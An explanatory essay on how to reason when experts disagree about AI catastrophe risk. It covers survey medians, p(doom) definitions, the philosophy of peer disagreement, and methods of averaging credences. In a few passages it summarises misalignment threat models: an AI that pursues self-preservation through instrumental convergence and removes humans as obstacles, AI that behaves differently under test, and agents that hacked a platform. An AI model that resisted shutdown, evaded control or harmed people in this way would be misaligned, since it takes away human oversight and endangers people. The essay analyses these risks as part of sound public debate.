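# How to respond rationally when experts stay divided over the risk of an AI catastrophe

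## The dispute and the ideas needed to think about it

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could cause a global disaster, or AI catastrophe for short. Some put the chance of one this century far below one in a million and others put it close to certainty, and structured attempts to bring the two sides together have barely changed either side's view. How likely should a rational person think such a catastrophe is when well-informed people give such different answers? This is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief.

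The founders of the field also disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI systems. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%, as Constantin reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026). He does not consider himself a "doomer", according to 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), and still believes AI could bring a bright future. He also thinks that an AI attack big enough to black out the world's power supply, or to bring down its payment systems for a week, could come by the end of 2027. Bengio wants guardrails like those on nuclear arms, he told AFP in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*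 (2026), and he repeated his warning in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He sees the central threat as autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision, as The Korea Times reported in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

LeCun does not worry "at all" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026). Andrew Ng, who helped start the Google Brain research team, said in New Delhi the same month that it is "ridiculous" for a company to claim its product could wipe out humanity, because technology does not work that way (NDTV Profit, *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'*, 2026). Ng had already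 told a US Senate forum much the same in 2023 (Constantin, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, 2026).

In philosophy, a person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. In this report, a pessimist is someone whose credence in an AI catastrophe this century is several per cent or more, and an optimist is someone whose credence is well below one per cent. The labels don't describe temperament, so Hinton can count as a pessimist even if he hopes for the best.

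### What one side fears and the other does not

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the possible causes into misuse (people use AI to do harm, say by designing a pathogen), misalignment (the system pursues something its makers did not want) and systemic risk (AI erodes human control over economies and politics without anyone intending it). Hinton's extinction warning is mainly about misalignment. A very capable system given a goal may work out subgoals that help with nearly any goal, such as staying switched on, a tendency AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. According to the account Ma reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026), these subgoals alone may give an AI a reason to get people out of the way, without anyone intending harm. 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* reports that Hinton told Channel 4 News a superintelligent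 system that saw people as an obstacle could easily get rid of them, and that he mentioned new viruses and access to nuclear weapons controls. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, argues in NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* that nobody knows how to reliably build in priorities that would rule this out, and that a system's behaviour under test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

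LeCun rejects most of this chain. In the remarks that 박 reported, he said that present systems mostly reproduce knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and programming, and that developers can tune them away from dangerous answers. He sees no way for a machine with superhuman powers to appear overnight, because he thinks AI improves gradually and field by field. Ng compares AI to aircraft, which engineers made safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reports that he acknowledges real dangers such as cyberattacks, but he treats them as practical engineering problems. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) calls the two outlooks AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". Much of the dispute seems to depend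 on whether anyone could still fix the problem after the first really serious failure. Aircraft designers learn from crashes, but Hinton replies that a takeover allows no second try.

### Why p(doom) figures are hard to compare

People in the field often sum up their view as a "p(doom)", their credence that AI ends in disaster. But "disaster" can stand for at least four events. The clearest is extinction. The second, existential catastrophe, covers extinction and any collapse from which humanity never recovers. Grey and Segerie add permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that no one can remove. The third, which a forecasting study may use instead, is the death of at least 10% of humanity. Grey and Segerie also use a 10% threshold for what they call catastrophic risk, but they count people *affected*, with recovery still possible, so mass unemployment could qualify. The fourth is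 loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction, whether or not anybody dies.

These events overlap, but they don't form a single scale from mild to severe. Extinction counts as both an existential catastrophe and the death of 10% of humanity, so nobody can consistently give it a higher credence than either. Neither of those two wider events implies the other, so either could get the higher credence. An engineered plague could kill a billion people and leave civilization able to rebuild, while a permanent AI-run dictatorship might kill relatively few. A hypothetical person could put 30% on a serious loss of control, 10% on an existential catastrophe and 3% on extinction. She could give any of these as her p(doom), so two people who quote 30% and 3% may not disagree at all.

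Many estimates also have no deadline. Field cites a 99% estimate of existential catastrophe from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and LeCun's "effectively zero", without a deadline for either. Turner's one in three covers the next ten years. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to NDTV Profit. The denials often concern a much shorter period. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) denies that AI will do so by 2030. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees virtually no chance of extinction by the same year, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (Geo News, 2026).

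If we read Hinton's range as 15% over thirty years and assume the danger is the same every year, the yearly risk is about 0.5% and the risk up to the end of 2030 is about 2%. If the danger grows as the systems improve, as pessimists usually expect, even less of it falls before 2030. So a person could accept Hinton's number for the coming decades and still agree with Huang about 2030. Hinton and Huang disagree about the long-run figure, which Huang also disputes. Forecasts can also seem to conflict because they assume different conditions. Turner says his one in three depends on what people do next, and a forecast that assumes nothing changes will differ from one that allows for a change of course.

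Hinton publicly puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10% to 20%. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), puts his "independent personal assessment" above 50%. "Independent" plausibly means before he makes any allowance for colleagues who think the danger is smaller. If so, disagreement alone lowered his answer by at least 30 percentage points. Philosophers have been debating whether disagreement should have this effect, mostly using a much more ordinary example.

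### The restaurant bill

The American philosopher David Christensen gave this example in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). You and four friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Everyone can see the bill. You and one friend each work out the shares in your heads. You become confident that each person owes $43, and your friend becomes just as confident that it is $45. The two of you have divided bills like this for years and have been right equally often, or nearly so. Neither of you is more tired or has had more wine than usual. What should you now think?

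Christensen answers that you should become much less confident in $43 and take $45 about as seriously. Suppose each of you gets such sums right nine times in ten and your mistakes are independent. Before your friend speaks, your credence in $43 should be 0.9. Her answer leaves three possibilities. You are right and she is wrong (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), she is right and you are wrong (also 0.09), or you are both wrong in different ways (at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Dividing each by their sum, 0.19, gives a credence of about 47% in $43, the same in $45, and about 5% in a third figure.

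The friend in this story is your epistemic peer, which means someone you considered as likely as you to be right on the question before you learned that you disagreed. If you judged her afterwards, you could argue that she said $45, that $45 is wrong, and that she is therefore worse at sums than you thought, which assumes that you are right. The result of the calculation also depends heavily on her being your peer. If she got only six sums in ten right, the same steps would leave you about 78% confident in $43.

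The printed total and the tip rate are direct evidence of what everyone owes, while her answer is evidence of whether you used those figures correctly. Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" for evidence about how well someone has reasoned. Lack of sleep or a drug that impairs arithmetic would also be higher-order evidence.

Christensen recommends conciliation here, which means moving your credence toward another person's because they disagree with you. Steadfastness means keeping your credence despite the disagreement, on the strength of your original reasons. A defender of steadfastness can point out that if you did the sum correctly, the numbers on the bill support $43 even though your friend made a mistake.

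Even Christensen allows for exceptions. Suppose your friend had announced that each person owes $450, which is more than the entire bill. You could rightly conclude that she has made a mistake and stay close to $43. When Ng calls the extinction claim ridiculous, or LeCun speaks of "paranoia" among AI lab staff, they treat the pessimists rather like the friend who says $450. Dismissing her answer is fair because both diners accept that one share cannot exceed the total. It is hard to find a check as uncontroversial as that in the argument about AI.

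The AI dispute differs from the restaurant case in four ways that matter later.

1. There is no early feedback. The diners can reach for a calculator, and they know each other's record from years of dinners. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, and waiting would help surprisingly little: thirty years of survival would favour someone who said 0% over someone who said 15% by a factor of only 1/0.85, or about 1.2. Smaller events could tell more, if people read them alike. In July 2026 agents run by the AI company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models. Hinton compared this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a warning of worse to come. LeCun blamed badly designed containment and said the agents had done as they were told.

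2. There is no agreed method. Both diners know how to divide a bill, so one of them has made a mistake that the other could point to. Huang complains that a number does not become scientific because a scientist said it, and Hinton, for his part, argues that nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed before, as Geo News reported. They draw opposite lessons, but neither of them claims to have the formula.

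3. The parties have unequal information. Everyone at the table sees the same bill, whereas staff at AI companies work with systems and hear conversations that outsiders do not. Marcus, though he rejects the 2030 scenario, accepts that Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before he went public with his fears, can probably testify to what people there think.

4. Many people are involved, and they influence one another. In the restaurant two people did two separate sums. Hinton and Bengio put their names to an open letter on AI containment with about 400 scientists, as Constantin reported in the piece on Hinton, and how much 400 names add to two depends on how many of the signatories got there on their own. If four diners copy the fifth, the table has done one calculation. The same discount applies to optimists who learned their optimism from one another.

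### The onlooker and the participant

A participant already holds one of the disputed views. Hinton and LeCun are participants, and so is a programmer who has studied the arguments and taken a side. An onlooker has no worked-out view and must decide whom to believe. Most legislators and most readers of the news are onlookers. In the restaurant example, the onlooker is a third friend who didn't do the sum and hears one friend say $43 and the other say $45.

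The participant asks how much another person's opinion should count against reasons she can inspect for herself. The onlooker has no such reasons, so he has no view of his own to be steadfast about. He has to decide how much weight to give each speaker, which is hard because each side gives him a reason to ignore the other by pointing to its commercial motives. Ng says that companies talk up the danger to win publicity, investors and rules that shut out free competitors. Hinton suggests that Nvidia profits from fast AI development.

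The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book advises readers to look at the arguments and judge for themselves. That advice is reasonable but limited. A reader who follows it joins the dispute with an opinion that is probably less expert than LeCun's or Bengio's, and one of those two still disagrees with him.

These people can respond in four ways. A participant can move toward the other side, as conciliation requires, and an onlooker can do something similar by settling between the two sides. A participant can keep her own assessment, as steadfastness permits. Either can give a wide range or no number at all instead of a single probability. Or they can defer to the better judges, if they can tell who those are.

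## How far apart the estimates are, and whether there are two camps

Newspapers quote people like Hinton and LeCun because they hold strong views, so surveys give a better idea of how opinion is distributed than these quotations do. Many of the useful figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects forecasts and studies how accurate they are. *Introducing LEAP* describes FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of experts including AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. FRI also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within months or a few years.

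### The 2026 medians

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in the ninth round of questions to its panel (Wave 9), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists answered for a world of slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and for a world of rapid progress by 2030, where it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' answers for both worlds, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their answers without any assumption about speed. The superforecasters' answers come from insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

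| Chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median expert, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median superforecaster, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' median estimate for 2100 is five times as high when they assume rapid AI progress as when they assume slow progress. When no speed is assumed, the experts' and superforecasters' medians differ by a factor of only two. By these medians, the speed of AI progress matters more than which group is asked, and an expert's single estimate partly reflects how fast they expect AI to progress.

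According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the optimistic and pessimistic panellists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead to protective rules, which is close to Ng's view that engineers learn from faults.

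FRI has also asked AI models the question. On 10 September 2026, the median estimate from four leading models was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, higher than the human experts' estimates. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. These models learned from human writing, including writing about AI risk, so it would be a mistake to treat their estimates as four independent ones.

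### Where the two groups agree

Experts and superforecasters agree more than one might expect about the risk of AI-driven disasters. In Wave 9, FRI asked how likely it is that AI drives an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, against 35% for the public. Both groups thought that such an event, if it occurs, has an even chance of coming by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

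Experts and superforecasters also expect powerful AI at about the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth round, held in April and May 2026, on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under the institute's demanding definition, a commercial system counts as AGI if it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree such a system exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median year is 2047 and the experts' is 2050, with a quarter of the experts' probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065.

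These dates depend on the panel agreeing, so they aren't plain forecasts of when AGI will arrive. But the superforecasters also gave an earlier date than the experts for a more concrete measure, when AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The superforecasters expected this by 2028, and the experts expected it by 2030.

The superforecasters expect AI to become capable about as soon as the experts do, and they think a serious accident or attack is slightly more likely than the experts think. Their estimates of catastrophe are lower because they think such an event is less likely to escalate into one that kills hundreds of millions of people.

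### Why other expert surveys look more alarming

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by late 2030 if governments and companies take no new precautions. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

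These figures are far higher than LEAP's 0.3% by 2030, but they use a much lower threshold for "catastrophic". More than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or severe damage to things like democratic norms would each qualify, while LEAP's definition requires about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues note this difference when they compare their results with an earlier FRI study.

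LEAP's smaller harm event is a fairer comparison because it shares the $100 billion threshold. The median expert gives it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031, the same order of magnitude as the Delphi figures. The comparison is still loose, because 50 deaths are enough to count as LEAP's event.

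The Delphi figures are also means, which a few high answers can raise sharply. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%.

Surveys of AI researchers have covered extinction more directly. In 2022 AI Impacts, a project that surveys machine-learning researchers, asked how likely an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction would be if machines reached human-level ability, and the median answer was 5%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey on extinction or extreme disempowerment, a broader outcome than extinction alone. A quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter answered 25% or more, with some as high as 100%. The spread is more informative than the median here, because even the middle half of the answers differ by up to a factor of 25.

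### The 2022 tournament

Most of what researchers know about the spread of individual answers comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI held from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts worked in teams, gave forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these medians for 2100.

| AI-caused event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
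|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of humans die within five years) | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 humans left) | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

The catastrophe question asked in 2022 is nearly the same as the one LEAP asked in 2026. The superforecasters' median hardly changed, from 2.13% to 2.4%, while the experts' median fell from 12% to 5%. That fall may come from a difference in who was surveyed, since only 30 AI experts answered in 2022 and LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers, so it doesn't show that experts became less worried.

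Different expectations about when AGI would arrive seem to explain only part of the two groups' disagreement in 2022. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070 and estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster said 1% and the median expert 6%. Without the assumption, the same respondents had given medians of 0.225% and 2%. Assuming AGI raised both numbers and reduced the ratio between them from about nine to six, so most of the gap remained. That fits the 2026 results, where the groups agree about AGI and still differ about catastrophe.

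### The spread inside each group

Individual estimates differ much more than the medians in these tables. FRI published the raw answers from 2022. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the question on extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero.

The superforecasters were far apart even if we set aside the two most extreme estimates, which alone determine the range. About a tenth of them, if not more, gave a probability of one in five million or less. The median was 0.38%, which is at least 19,000 times as high.

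The 29 AI experts' answers were closer together. Two gave far lower answers than the rest, whose answers ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. For extinction by 2030, though, the AI experts' answers covered about ten orders of magnitude. Disagreement about whether dangerous AI could exist by a given date probably affects the answers more when the date is near. Someone who thinks it impossible by 2030 will answer almost zero for that year but may still give 5% for 2100.

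LEAP's experts differ widely too, and each of them is unsure. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and about half to the uncertainty each person expressed about her own forecast. This result covers all of LEAP's questions, most of which are not about catastrophe, but it is a reason not to picture the experts as each certain of a different number.

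### One peak or two

People often describe the dispute as a split between two camps. If they are right, a chart of everyone's estimate of the risk should have two peaks, one near zero and one well above it, with few people in between. The chart's scale also affects whether two peaks appear.

Suppose seven people give odds for an AI catastrophe of 1 to 1,000, 1 to 100, 1 to 10, even, 10 to 1, 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. Each person's odds are ten times the previous person's, so the seven are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of odds. As percentages, their answers are about 0.1%, 1%, 9%, 50%, 91%, 99% and 99.9%. On a percentage scale, they look like two camps, with three people below 10%, three above 90% and one in the middle.

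The scale can also hide structure in the estimates. Hanania observes that the experts' 2022 answers for extinction by 2100 lie roughly evenly between 0.1% and 100% on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by ten. If the answers were spread exactly evenly, a third would fall between 0.1% and 1%, a third between 1% and 10%, and a third above 10%. On a linear scale, the two thirds below 10% would form one tall pile and the rest a long thin tail, so a reader would see a low-risk consensus with some alarmed exceptions.

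Logarithmic charts can't show zero, so whoever draws one must leave out the people who answered zero or plot them at an arbitrary value, such as one in a quadrillion, where they look like a separate camp of extreme optimists. A logarithmic scale also puts one in a billion as far from one in a hundred million as 1% is from 10%, although hardly anyone would act differently on the two smaller numbers.

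No scale is correct for every purpose, so a convincing case for two camps should hold on more than one. The 2022 data don't provide such a case. On a logarithmic scale the experts' answers look evenly spread, and a sample of 29 people is too small to show a shallow dip in the middle. If opinion were spread exactly evenly, we would expect about ten people in each third of the range, but chance alone could easily put seven in the middle third and eleven in each of the others.

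The experts and the superforecasters may be two camps, but their different medians are only weak evidence that the estimates have two peaks. As a rough check, two bell curves of equal size and width merge into a single hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. A standard deviation measures how far answers typically fall from the average. For answers spread evenly across three orders of magnitude, as most of the experts' are, it is about 0.87 orders of magnitude, so the centres would have to differ by a factor of more than 50. The medians for extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of eight, and the superforecasters' wider spread makes two peaks even less likely. Real answers don't follow neat bell curves, so this check does not rule out two peaks.

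Profession also doesn't reliably predict opinion. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe happens before AI is advanced enough to take over. These forecasters were clearly not in the optimists' camp, although a takeover is a different event from the death of 10% of humanity.

### How recruitment makes camps

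In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a later report from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the "concerned" participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, nearly 170 times the 0.12% given by the "skeptical" participants. But FRI had chosen these 22 people because they disagreed. All the concerned participants were domain experts, and most of the skeptical ones were superforecasters.

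Choosing people in this way produces two camps from almost any population. If a large group's estimates were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 0.1% and 100%, inviting only people below 0.5% and above 10% would create two camps and leave out the 43% of the group in between. FRI had a good reason to recruit this way, since it wanted to learn why such people disagree. A television producer who books one guest from each side selects people in much the same way, but less carefully.

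A yes-or-no question can also make a smooth range of opinion look like two camps. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Two researchers who put the risk of catastrophe at 4% and 6% could easily answer that question differently, while one at 6% could give the same answer as one at 90%.

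There is strong evidence that estimates differ enormously and that superforecasters tend to give lower ones than AI experts. There is only weak evidence that the estimates form two separate clusters. "Pessimist" and "optimist" are convenient names for the two ends of the range, but many informed people are neither, including the median superforecaster of 2026, whose estimate was 2.4%.

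## The case for moving toward the other side

Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and an optimist puts it at 0.12%, the figures from the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. They have read the same papers and argued for weeks, and before they began, each considered the other an equally good judge of such questions. Christensen would say that both should move toward the other's estimate, as in his example of the two diners. The argument for moving is fairly strong, but it leaves open how far to move, which matters a lot when the estimates are this far apart.

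### Why your own verdict earns no bonus

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts from a horse race whose finish you and a friend both watch. Beforehand, you would have said that if you disagreed about the winner, you were equally likely to be mistaken. You become confident that horse A won, and she becomes just as confident that horse B did. Elga thinks you should now give yourself a 50% chance of being right.

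Elga argues for this by supposing the opposite, that you may stay 70% confident in your own verdict whenever you and your friend disagree. If you disagree on a hundred races, one of you is right each time, and you never learn the official results, you should expect to have been right about 70 times and your friend about 30. You should therefore be almost certain that you are the better judge, though all you have learned is that you disagreed a hundred times. Elga calls this bootstrapping and finds it absurd. It would be just as absurd if you really were the better judge, because comparing verdicts could not have told you so.

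The AI dispute resembles those hundred races. Participants have disagreed for years about what each new model or incident means, and mostly nothing has settled who was right. If pessimists and optimists had each scored every disagreement in their own favour, each side would by now think the other hopeless at the subject.

According to Elga, your credence that you are right after a disagreement should equal the credence you would have had beforehand in being right if a disagreement of this kind arose. That earlier credence must set aside your reasoning on the disputed question, but it can take into account the circumstances of the disagreement. For example, if you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you would have put 80% on her being the one at fault in a hot-day disagreement, then you can stay at 80% when one occurs.

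This also explains why you can dismiss a fellow diner's answer when she says your share is larger than the whole bill. Before doing the sum, you would expect that if her answer seemed crazy to you, she had probably made a mistake. But Elga also considers a case where she finds your answer equally crazy, and each of you was right in about half of your earlier disagreements like this one. Then you should be only 50% confident that you are the one who is right. By the same reasoning, LeCun's impression that the pessimists are paranoid gives him no reason to favor his own view if they find his confidence just as baffling. He would need a separate reason to think that his sense of the absurd is more reliable than theirs.

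Gregory Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, reaches much the same conclusion by considering an onlooker's view in his 2017 essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*. In his example, Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak, while Beatrice, who is equally good at identifying trees, is 40% confident. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, has no reason to favour either, so he settles on 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should also move to 60%.

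Adam may object that he has seen the leaves and Oliver hasn't. Lewis replies that Adam's 80% already reflects his reading of the leaves, just as Beatrice's 40% reflects hers. If Adam moves to 60% and then edges back up because the leaves look so oak-like, he is counting his own reading twice.

Lewis also has a betting argument, which I think is weaker, or at least incomplete. Oliver sells Adam, for 75 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if the tree is an oak, and buys the same ticket from Beatrice for 45 pence. Both think they have a bargain, but their disagreement means that together they lose 30 pence to Oliver whatever the tree is. But if the chance of an oak is 80%, Adam made a good bet and Beatrice bears the whole loss. To show that *Adam* should move, Lewis still needs the premise that neither of them has any reason to think they are the better judge.

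Oliver has no view of his own to defend, so he can easily move to the middle. A participant in the disagreement has to treat a conclusion she worked out herself as one instrument's reading, when an equally good instrument shows something else. Lewis argues that she and Oliver should still end up with the same number. Oliver's difficulty comes earlier, when he has to judge from outside whether Adam and Beatrice really are equally good.

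### Two ways to find the middle

The obvious way to compromise between 20% and 0.12% is to add them and halve the result, which gives 10.06%. Another way is to take the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the pessimist's are 1 to 4 and the optimist's are about 1 to 832. Their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is about 1 to 58, or a probability of 1.7%.

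| | Pessimist, from 20% | Optimist, from 0.12% | Both end at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | down 9.9 points; odds fall by a factor of 2.2 | up 9.9 points; odds rise by a factor of 93 | 10.06% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | down 18.3 points; odds fall by a factor of 14 | up 1.6 points; odds rise by a factor of 14 | 1.7% |

Both rules treat the two people equally. The average moves them the same number of percentage points, and the geometric mean changes their odds by the same factor. The optimist could fairly object that the average multiplies his odds by 93 while cutting the pessimist's by only a little more than half. She could just as fairly object that the geometric mean moves her nearly all the way to his number.

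The phrase "equal weight" doesn't settle which rule to use. According to Weber, philosophers usually take it to mean the plain average. But Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, argue that its essential idea is only that the answer should depend on the numbers and not on whose they are. Both rules meet that condition, since each would give the same result if the pessimist and the optimist swapped credences. Elga also says that his view does not in general amount to averaging. In the horse race, one of the two verdicts was right, whereas no result will ever show that the chance of catastrophe was 20%. Elga's definition here requires the credence you would have had, beforehand, on hearing that two such judges would arrive at 20% and 0.12%, and hardly anyone can readily say what that would be.

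I think the best reason for averaging is that it is correct if you believe one of the two has read the evidence properly and you can't tell which. You then give each a 50% chance of being the one to trust, and half of 20% plus half of 0.12% is 10.06%. An average also prevents one extreme answer from overriding all the others, whereas the geometric mean would be zero if the optimist said exactly zero, even if ninety-nine pessimists disagreed.

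On the other hand, the average barely changes when a low estimate gets even lower. If the optimist said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the average would fall only from 10.06% to 10.00%, while the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. This favors the geometric mean if you think both parties are weighing the same considerations and each is misjudging their strength by some unknown factor. Such errors multiply the odds, so it makes sense to average the odds geometrically.

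The result of averaging also depends on whether the parties average before or after learning new evidence. Suppose both learn of an accident that they agree is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. This multiplies anyone's odds of catastrophe by four. If they had already averaged, their shared 10.06% rises to 30.9%. If they hear of the accident first, the pessimist goes to 50%, the optimist to 0.48%, and the average is 25.2%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 6.5% in either order. Easwaran and colleagues count this dependence on order among the main defects of averaging.

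A defender of averaging can reasonably reply that if only one of the two is the judge to trust, the accident is also evidence about which one, because the pessimist thought such an accident more likely. After the accident, she deserves about 61% of the weight, and with that weight the second route also gives 30.9%. So averaging can cope with new evidence if people keep revising how much they trust each other, a step that simple averaging leaves out.

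Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that the right way to combine probabilities depends partly on whether people formed them from shared or private information. For AI, much also depends on how you think the experts have gone wrong. If you think either the "controllable tool" picture or the "uncontrollable agent" picture is broadly right, you have a reason to average their probabilities. If you think both sides see the same mixture of dangers and safeguards but disagree about how much each matters, you have a reason to prefer the geometric mean. I don't see a decisive argument for either method, and the sixfold gap between the results matters for how large a risk an onlooker should plan for.

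When more than two people average their estimates, the result can also depend on the order in which they meet. Suppose the pessimist averages with the optimist, then with a third peer who says 2.4%. She ends at 6.2%. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends at 5.7%, and if she averages all three numbers at once, she gets 7.5%. The easy remedy is to collect everyone's original number and combine them once, but this requires people to remember their original numbers and be willing to report them.

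### Keeping two numbers

Lewis recommends that people keep two credences separate. The first, often called an impression, is based on the evidence and arguments as they see them. The second, their all-things-considered credence, also takes into account what everyone else thinks. If our pessimist averages, she can say that her impression is 20% and her all-things-considered credence is 10%. Hinton seems to do something similar, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that his independent assessment is well above the range he gives in public.

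The distinction matters because people who report only their all-things-considered credences make others count the same opinion several times. Imagine one pessimist and nine optimists, all peers, who speak in turn. The pessimist goes first and says 20%. The first optimist averages this with her own impression of 0.12% and reports 10.06%. The second optimist averages both reports with his own impression of 0.12% and also gets 10.06%, as does every optimist after him.

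An outsider who averages the ten reported estimates gets about 11%, while the average of the ten people's own impressions is 2.1%. Every optimist was trying to be fair, but as a group they gave the first speaker's opinion far too much influence. The first speaker would also have too much influence if one optimist spoke first and nine pessimists followed. All nine would report 10.06%, although the average of the ten impressions would be 18%.

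So someone asked in public how likely a catastrophe is should ideally give both numbers, or at least say which one she is giving. Lewis thinks the impression is usually more useful to report, since other people can combine it with their own. A researcher who asks only for "your probability" can't know whether Hinton's answer already takes LeCun's opinion into account.

The all-things-considered number is the right one for decisions that depend on how likely the catastrophe is, such as whether a government should pay for an expensive safeguard. A researcher choosing what to study can work from her own impression instead. Suppose ten researchers each pursue a different idea, and each idea has a 10% chance of being right, independently of the others. Each researcher should think her own idea is probably wrong. Yet there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten is right, and nobody will find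 out which unless people spend years on ideas they expect to fail. So a researcher can defend her impression in print and look for evidence that would persuade the doubters, while believing something more moderate.

Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who says he reaches his conclusions about macroeconomics independently of the consensus but thinks a dictator should carry out the consensus policy, even if Sumner were the dictator. This approach also answers the worry that nobody would discover anything if everybody deferred. Lewis admits that spending a career on a view one expects to be a dead end may be psychologically difficult, and that people who make discoveries may need to be overconfident.

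### Why ten people can count for fewer than ten

Elga accepts that if 99 people you count as peers have independently assessed a question, your own view should carry only about a hundredth of the weight. He finds this a little odd but thinks we should get used to it. It is ordinary in arithmetic, where nobody would stick to their own answer if 99 competent people had each done the sum alone and all got the same different answer.

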